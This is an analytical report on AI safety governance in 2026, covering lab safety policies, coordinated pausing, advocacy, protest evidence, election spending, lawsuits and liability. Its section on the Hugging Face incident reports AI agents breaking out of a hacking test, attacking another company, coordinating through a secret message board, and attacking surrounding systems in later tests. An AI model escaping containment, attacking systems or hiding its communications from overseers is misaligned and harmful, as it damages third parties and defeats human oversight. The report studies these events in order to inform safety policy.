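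Evaluations have also become harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the danger is low. Passing them does not show that the danger is high, either. Laboratory trials with people would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic (2026) also reported in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

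### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An outside analysis described by Fortune (2026) found that the agents coordinated through a secret messaging board. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

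The incident is evidence about whether companies use the safeguards they have, as well as about alignment. OpenAI was already monitoring its agents, but not in every training run and test where they could use tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had adequate protection against this particular failure but had not applied it where the agents were running.

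OpenAI later built a test from the incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is an improvement on a known problem, but a company can write such a test only once it knows what to look for. Anthropic similarly added tests after its own models caused cybersecurity incidents. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

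### Do companies keep their commitments?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would eventually require something like it.

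Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish theirs. The policy also led Anthropic to build and, in May 2025, deploy better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But those safeguards were affordable, and Anthropic could build them alone.

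In February 2026, before it reached the more demanding levels, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It gave three reasons: evaluations could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

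The new version replaces fixed requirements with public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and with reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits it to delaying development in two situations involving highly capable models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress:

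| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

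Anthropic has no obligation to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. A race is most dangerous in that situation, which is also when a promise to pause would have set the company back most. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which a company can do without a policy.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since the old policy did produce safeguards. But the episode shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise before it becomes hard to keep, so other developers and governments cannot safely rely on such promises when they plan.

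OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face incident is better evidence that companies will sometimes slow down. It paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also widened its monitoring and moved work into more isolated systems, at what it called great cost and delay. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it later confirmed that it had. It released Astra less than a month after the first warning, with the model's most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

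On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Safety frameworks are meant to make a company slow down when its own tests suggest a model could be dangerous, and OpenAI did so. However, OpenAI alone decided how long to wait, and it paused training only after its agents had attacked another company.

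A pause by one company also does little to slow the others. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways for developers to stop together after a model fails an evaluation. They could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree beforehand to stop, let a single auditor decide for all of them, or obey a law requiring it. The voluntary version needs the least preparation, but it leaves each company free to carry on if its rivals do. A prior agreement gives each company some reason to expect the others to stop, although competition law may make companies wary of signing one.

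Semafor reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have also suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, so that help may come late. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers have signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. But only an agreement or a law would oblige any company to slow down.

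### Is the bottleneck political will or research?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, argues that additional effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The post claims that known precautions go unused because most powerful people do not believe the problem exists. The author has met with some of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and estimates, partly from those meetings, that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI.

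The post cites a rating by SaferAI that gives Anthropic the highest score of any company, 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of them would score 59%. The post also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He once thought solving misalignment would require some deep insight. He now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother with.

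Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, has tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people at each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. These are tentative personal judgements, and according to the post, he has since lowered his estimate of the benefit of political will.

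The case for putting research first is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, as the post concedes. If no existing method is adequate, companies would still lose control even if they were all forced to use every one. Governments might manage a moratorium for some years, but it would only postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to find a better method. SaferAI's figures are also consistent with this view, because 59% is still far from full marks.

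Research can also reduce the political will that safety requires. OpenAI extended its expensive monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company. Companies would hardly need a law to make them adopt a method that took a few thousand training examples and did not weaken the product. If the results of Chen and colleagues hold up, some alignment training may meet both conditions.

The post replies that a hard research problem is a reason to want more political will, since only governments can secure the time to solve it. This seems right if superintelligence is a few years away. Good research is no use if it arrives after the first uncontrollable system, and research alone does little to make companies wait for it. If superintelligence is several decades away, the case for concentrating on research is much stronger.

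The Hugging Face incident supports the post's position on the models of 2026, because OpenAI had safeguards it was not using. But Astra's reduced monitorability supports the researchers when it comes to much stronger models, because a government cannot enforce a test that no longer gives a clear answer. Greenblatt's lower figure also depends on technical work continuing during the slowdown. So few people work on advocacy that the post is probably right that the next person would help most there, but its title overstates the case.

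### Should people worried about AI work at AI companies?

Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which developers often keep to themselves for months. Developers also control what outsiders can investigate. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident, it limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour behind the incident had emerged in May. Staff can see much more. Anthropic's policy gives regular employees access to its unredacted risk reports and lets them report breaches anonymously. If Greenblatt is roughly right that only ten people at each company are trying to implement safety measures, adding one competent person could make a noticeable difference.

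Critics reply that safety staff speed up the race. Their work makes models more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and their presence reassures customers and governments. For example, OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before it could release Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, so the people who built the safeguards also made the release possible. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to develop AI more safely, and it is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

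How much harm this does depends on what would have happened otherwise. The safeguards were a clear gain if OpenAI would have released Astra anyway, but they may have shortened the time available to everyone else if it would have waited a year. A company can also replace an employee who refuses a job, possibly with someone less worried, though rare specialists are harder to replace.

What someone does at an AI company matters more than which company they work for. Someone who makes models more capable contributes directly to the race, whatever their motives, while someone who looks for hidden misbehaviour adds much less to the product and may find a reason to stop a release. They also need a way to take that finding to the board or an outside evaluator, because otherwise an executive who wants to launch can ignore it.

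## What can advocacy, protest and elections achieve?

A safety researcher who finds a reason to delay a model still has to persuade an executive. Advocates try to change what the executive may legally do, or the consequences of ignoring the warning. They can brief lawmakers and draft bills for them, win over the public and hope that lawmakers follow, or spend money to elect different lawmakers. Each approach can win signatures, headlines or seats without leading to a law, so the best measure of each is how far it has got towards changing what developers must do.

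### Briefing lawmakers and drafting bills

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has an unusually well-documented lobbying record. It began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them, and about three of its staff do this work full time. They ask for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction and invite the politician to sign a public statement, which says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed. About half of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

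These figures come from lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post written with a co-author, which compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Three of the comparisons are especially useful:

| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Staff working on politicians |
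|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 3 to 5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

The post concludes that ControlAI recruits at or near the fastest rate of any campaign in the comparison. This is a little generous, because 32 of the 125 politicians sit in the devolved legislatures, and recruiting the other 93 in 16 months is slower than the People's Pledge managed. However, the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a cause that most voters already supported, while hardly any politician had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started. But ControlAI's statement is fairly easy to sign, since it asks the government to keep a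 promise it had already made.

The Big Ask is the more useful comparison because it ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent a little over 10,000 emails, which, according to the post, produced five to ten signatures. If the climate campaign is a guide, ControlAI has achieved the early part of a successful campaign but does not yet have the mass support that helped turn MPs' signatures into an act.

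Advocacy in the UK has got as far as draft legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI drew up, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government refused. Private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

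The government also rejected the emergency shutdown power. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to acting alone, but it doesn't apply to a shutdown order for a dangerous system running in a British data centre.

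Ministers also heard much more from the AI industry and its supporters. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with them between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. Meetings don't prove influence, but access to ministers matters because they decide whether the government will support a law, while backbenchers can only ask for one.

Research on lobbying suggests that the AI industry's main advantage may be the status quo rather than money. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington. Money was a poor predictor of which side won, partly because rich groups often lined up on both sides. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage. Few laws restrict the development of frontier models, so on most questions AI companies are defending existing policy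 and advocates need to change it.

### Did the briefings change British policy?

On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cybersecurity bill, rather than a ban. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based.

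On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was at a tipping point. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that controlling AI will be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The September letter had asked him to use that year to seek an international agreement. Its signatories wanted a prohibition, but he is seeking agreement on guardrails such as independent checks and incident reporting.

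ControlAI probably deserves some of the credit, but other causes look more important. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points to the summer's attacks by OpenAI's agents, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a public warning from a senior Anthropic researcher. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI already had its 125 signatures in May, and the government acted only after the incidents. But because of its briefings, some MPs had a bill and a specific request ready when ministers became worried. If ControlAI caused even a small share of the change, the three salaries were well worth paying.

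The same method has worked fairly well in other countries. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) says that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and that its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!* reports that ControlAI advised on the legislation. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) says both bills were still in committee after the November elections. Unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

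### What does the public want?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The bills of 2026 propose much the same thing, but there is no evidence that the statement led to them. It more certainly lets politicians of either party support a ban without looking eccentric.

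American voters had become hostile to AI by the November 2026 midterms. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI will do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But pre-election polls ranked AI low among the issues that decide votes, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

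The wording may explain much of the difference. People can call AI a major factor when asked about it directly and still rank prices, health care and immigration above it when they have to choose. The 56% figure also combines AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills. People who expect AI to do more harm than good might be thinking of jobs, fraud or their children's homework. A legislator can't tell from these answers how many voters want to stop companies building superintelligence, or how many would still want to if that slowed medical progress.

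### Does peaceful protest work?

Protesters have asked AI companies to stop frontier development and governments to make them stop. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two others did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. The London strikers wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would halt frontier development if its competitors did. The strikes ended without that promise. Marches in London and San Francisco in early 2026 drew hundreds of people. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the idea of pacing development, but they did so after much larger shocks, and the change would be hard to trace to the protests.

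Evidence on whether protest works has to come mainly from protests about other issues. The effect is hard to measure because people protest where they already have support, so a place with a large rally may have voted the same way without one. In *Do protests work?*, Michael Dickens, who also reviewed AI advocacy for Rethink Priorities, looks for studies that avoid this problem. He had donated to a group that organises protests against AI, and says he would prefer to find that protests work.

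Most of the studies he accepts use rain to estimate the effect of rallies. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains in a particular county on the day of a rally has nothing to do with the county's politics. Researchers work out how much rain each place normally gets, then compare places that were unexpectedly wet with places that were unexpectedly dry. If people in the dry places later vote differently, the larger rallies there are the likely reason.

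Madestam and colleagues (2013) used rainfall to estimate the effect of the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. In the 2,758 counties they studied, rain on that day lowered the Republican vote in the 2010 midterms by about 1.04% of the population and the Republican share of the vote by about 1.55 percentage points. (Dickens incorrectly gives the election as 2012.) Rain did not increase the Democratic vote, so the rallies seem to have brought out sympathisers rather than changed opponents' minds.

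The researchers then tested the result in two ways. First, they found that rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how the same counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed. Second, they repeated the analysis with rain on 627 other dates, and almost none gave as large an effect. The second test matters because neighbouring counties get the same weather, so the 2,758 counties provide much less evidence than 2,758 separate experiments would.

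Dickens calculates that each additional protester was associated with about 12.6 additional Republican votes. A bigger rally gets more press coverage and recruits more volunteers, who keep working until the election, so the figure doesn't mean that each protester personally persuaded a dozen people.

Other protests give less certain results:

| Protest | Outcome | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
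|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable views of environmental protection, 1977 to 1993 | +0.9 points overall, +1.7 among people under 20 | The overall effect could be chance |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates in 2018 | +2.5 points | Rain did not predict turnout, so the researchers chose other weather measures |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic share of the presidential vote | +2.7 points | Weather in 6 of 9 unrelated periods also "predicted" the vote |

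Dickens leaves out the Black Lives Matter study because of those failed checks. Combining the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results gives an average gain of 1.59 points, although he had to use opinions instead of votes for Earth Day. If researchers had also done three equally precise studies that found no effect and never published them, the average would fall to 0.80 points, only just distinguishable from zero. He is 90% confident that protest works in some circumstances. The evidence supports that modest claim, but three studies are too few to show how often protests fail. He also found evidence that violent protest has the opposite effect.

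*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, is a broader study with much less encouraging results. It examines 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022. It tracks online interest, opinion surveys, election results and politicians' behaviour before and after each wave began, and compares places with more and less protest. The protests caused a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on nearly everything else, with the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests as the main exception.

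The two sets of findings can be reconciled because researchers who study a single protest tend to choose a famous one, while the working paper includes waves that most people have forgotten. The paper's average is therefore a better guide to what the next protest will achieve, and the Tea Party shows what an unusually successful one can do.

Votes are also only one step towards a law. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activists, describes a German study of the Fridays for Future school strikes. Legislators whose districts had more of these protests posted more about climate change and engaged more with climate policy in parliamentary debates. Repeated protests increased the effect. The result is encouraging for advocates who want legislators to raise an issue, but a speech commits a legislator to much less than a vote does.

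The evidence is hard to apply to AI. The rain studies looked at very large, nationwide American protests whose demands were within ordinary politics. The AI marches have been small, and some marchers want to halt a technology that millions of people use every day. The Tea Party could also turn anger into votes because its supporters knew which party to vote for. Organizers of AI protests can probably expect some press coverage and new recruits, but they shouldn't count on moving votes until they can fill streets in many cities at once and point to candidates who disagree about AI.

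### What did election money achieve in 2026?

Two networks of political committees opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, got most of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First supports stricter rules. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

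| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

NDTV Profit reports these totals, but the win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and it lost several of its riskier bets, including a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

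The most direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost. Public First, which wanted regulation, spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. One race isn't enough to show that the money made no difference. Bores's defeat drew such strong objections from OpenAI's employees that Brockman abandoned a further $25 million donation to the winning side.

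Both networks concentrated on primaries, where money probably goes further because few people vote and many of them have never heard of the candidates. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that by late October they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. They therefore had little to do with the Democrats' capture of both chambers in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several winners who campaigned against data centres, but also a strong national swing that would have helped Democrats whatever they said about AI.

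Some of the new members may matter more than the totals, because they can now draft federal AI laws. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's broadest state AI laws. Donations were less reliable at changing candidates' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

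A new federal law still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. It then needs the signature of President Trump, who has said that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. Democrats can hold hearings and call company executives as witnesses, but they cannot pass a law without Republicans. Companies that want no new rules can stop a bill by blocking it at any one of these steps.

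Supporters of state regulation do have the advantage on one important question, whether a single federal system should override the states' AI laws. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* identifies this as the main dispute between the networks. The industry's allies need Congress to act, so supporters of state regulation win if it does nothing. Election spending by safety advocates will probably do more over the next two years to protect existing state laws than to produce a strict federal one.

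### Can advocacy do more harm than good?

If AI safety becomes a cause of one party, it will advance only when that party is in power. The midterms increased this risk, because Democrats won while attacking technology companies and Republicans received most of the large industry donations. The Conservative Environment Network in Britain illustrates the risk. It once had more than 130 MPs, all from one party, and fell to 49 after the 2024 election.

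AI has not yet divided the parties in this way. Sobel's supporters come from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. Mynet reports that in July 2026 Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored a bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems. Public First also backed Republicans, several of whom lost. Bills need Republican votes to pass the Senate, so advocates have good reason to spend more time with Republicans than the election results might suggest.

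Dickens worries that past advocacy encouraged people to build AI by talking about its power. This concern mattered more when few people took AI seriously. Burnham now speaks to the heads of AI companies himself, so he would learn little new about AI's power from a ControlAI briefing. Still, the Cabinet committee he has created is supposed to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and an official may accept everything an advocate says about AI's abilities and conclude that the country needs more AI.

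Advocates could also lose officials' trust, for example by predicting a disaster that does not happen when they said it would, or by demanding something no minister could deliver. The British case is mildly reassuring. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government rejected the ban but remained open to narrower measures on national security, so the demand had not ended discussion. Spending on elections may be riskier. One reader commenting on an article in Transformer, a newsletter about AI politics, argued that spending heavily in contested primaries turns potential allies away. And when half of a group's money comes from a frontier developer, opponents can easily say that the rules the group wants will help that company.

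Dickens argues that if peaceful protests don't backfire, milder forms of advocacy probably don't either, though he admits he has no direct evidence. The inference is weak for private briefings. Most of the thousands of strangers a protest reaches will soon forget a bad one, but a minister's staff deal with a few advocates and remember them. Dickens is more convincing when he says that advocates must eventually risk a backfire, because nobody gets a policy adopted without asking for it. Waiting makes sense only if there is a reason to think a later attempt would go better.

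### Should advocates talk about extinction or nearer harms?

Advocates also disagree about what to tell people. One group wants to say plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone. Another would start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children and data centres that raise electricity bills.

Campaigns about nearer harms clearly win votes. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, while Landes, citing a different count, says about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed. But supporters of these measures worried mainly about bills, noise and strain on local services. A developer can satisfy them by paying for its own power station, and then train the same model. Likewise, Representative Valerie Foushee, one of the main recipients of Public First's money, has promised to regulate chatbots, which would protect some users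 without limiting what companies train.

One argument for talking about extinction is that people who accept the risk will ask for measures that address it. Miotti goes further and says that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat. This seems wrong, since a slowdown would give researchers time to look for a way to control AI systems that could cause extinction, but he is right that a campaign for slower progress could succeed without anyone agreeing where to stop. There is also a moral argument that advocates who believe extinction is the main danger would mislead the people they want to recruit by talking only about electricity bills. Those people might feel used when they found out.

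Lawmakers don't seem to find the risk of extinction from AI too strange to discuss. About half of those who agreed to meet ControlAI signed a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence. However, politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open-minded than those who ignore the email, and nobody briefed a similar group about jobs for comparison. ControlAI's message is also less focused on extinction than its reputation suggests. Its statement gives equal weight to national security, and its British bill defines superintelligence by the capacity to damage the country's security and make human authorities ineffective. Ministers already have a duty to prevent that, whatever they think about extinction.

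Advocates may therefore do best to open with security when talking to officials, provided they say openly that extinction is part of the danger. Raising nearer-term harms with the public can bring in useful allies, as long as the measure they support also restrains the most capable AI systems. Requiring independent testing of new models could do this, unlike making electricity cheaper. Dickens's brief review of past regulation suggests that weak rules lead to stronger ones more often than not, though it includes examples in both directions, so a testing law may be worth having even if it falls well short of a ban.

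Rather than wait for a study, campaigners could send randomly chosen legislators a briefing on either extinction or nearer harms, then record who agrees to meet, who signs and, a year or two later, who votes for limits on frontier models.

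## Can courts, insurers, investors and employees change what companies build?

Investors can refuse to fund frontier developers, employees can leave, and anyone a developer has harmed can sue, all without a new law. The effect of losing an investor or employee depends largely on how easily the developer can replace them.

| Who has leverage | What they can withhold or impose | How easily the company can replace them |
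|---|---|---|
| Injured people, rivals, state attorneys general | Damages, court orders, disclosure of documents | It cannot choose who sues, but it can settle or appeal |
| Insurers | Cover, or lower premiums for safer conduct | Fairly easily, by setting aside its own money |
| Investors | The next round of funding | Easily, while others want to invest |
| Directors | Approval of plans, the chief executive's job | With difficulty on paper, but quickly if staff and investors revolt |
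| Customers | Revenue | Easily one at a time, less easily if many leave |
| Employees | Skills and inside knowledge | Within months for most, hardly at all for a few |
| Residents, local officials, grid operators | Building permits, electricity | By moving, or by generating its own power |

### Lawsuits and the documents they bring out

The best-known lawsuit against a frontier developer, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, failed because he sued too late. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business. He asked the court to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, to undo the company's restructuring, and to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine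 jurors took less than two hours to find that he had missed the deadline for suing. The judge accepted their finding and dismissed the claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* notes that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late. As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk promised to appeal, but the judge suggested he would struggle because the jury had settled a question of fact, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains.

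Musk's other claims are about competition. In the same case, he argues that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive deals, but the judge has expressed doubt because AI companies compete so fiercely. His companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over its agreement to put ChatGPT on Apple's phones, with a trial due on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Musk owns a competing AI developer, and winning either case would probably speed up the race between companies.

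According to Gold and Delouya, the trial did make public hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, including Brockman's diaries. In the New York Times's copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But a court orders only what is relevant to the claim, and the Musk papers are mostly about who wanted control and money years ago. A suit over the attack on Hugging Face could be much more informative. OpenAI limited its outside investigators to one week of events, whereas a judge could order it to produce the warnings it had missed since May.

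Many people are suing OpenAI over injuries. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists cases over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, a mass shooting at Florida State University and the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits. Eight state attorneys general sued in the same week, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say that many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled in August.

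These cases could establish that a chatbot's maker is responsible for a defective design, and courts might later apply that principle to a model that helped someone build a weapon. But the likely remedies are much narrower, and OpenAI could add age checks, refer distressed users to a doctor, compensate every family and still train a far more capable model the next month. Injury suits also tend to concern released products, so they may not cover harm from systems still in testing, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

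People worried about extinction have argued on online forums over whether to fund artists and writers who sue AI companies. Supporters say that companies can lobby to weaken a new law but can only try to win a lawsuit. Opponents reply that appeals may not finish in time, that a defeat can set a precedent that favours the company, and that nuisance suits would turn sympathetic employees against the people behind them. They add that royalties would satisfy the artists without making AI safer. This last objection is hard to answer, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and went on building larger models.

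### Why does liability price extreme harm badly?

Liability is supposed to make companies careful because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. This doesn't work when the harm exceeds the company's assets.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But if the company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. The company would therefore lose money on average by spending $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion in expected damage.

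Liability is even less of a deterrent when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages. A company that thought only about lawsuits would ignore the chance of killing everyone. Its owners have another reason to be careful, since they would die too, but they may give this less weight if they think a rival will take the same risk anyway.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed dealing with this through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would also charge the company for the larger risk. In the example, liability leaves $95 billion of expected damage unpaid. If the model also had a 20% chance of causing a near miss, a court would have to award $475 billion after one to make up the difference. At a 10% chance, the award would have to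 be $950 billion, which is more than the company has. Punitive damages therefore work best when near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

American courts would probably not award anything close to these sums. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual loss, so an escape that did $10 million of damage would normally cost the company less than $100 million in punitive damages. Legislators would have to set a different rule for AI, and that rule might not survive a constitutional challenge.

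Another proposal is compulsory insurance, which would make the company pay for the risk before anything went wrong and give the insurer a reason to inspect its safeguards. If the law required $1 trillion of cover in the example, a fair premium would be about $10 billion a year, assuming the 1% chance is annual. That is twice the company's expected cost without insurance, but only a tenth of the expected damage. Insurers also have little to base a price on, since no AI catastrophe has happened. They would have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would never have to pay a claim for it. Their inspections would reduce that risk only if the precautions that prevent large accidents also prevent extinction.

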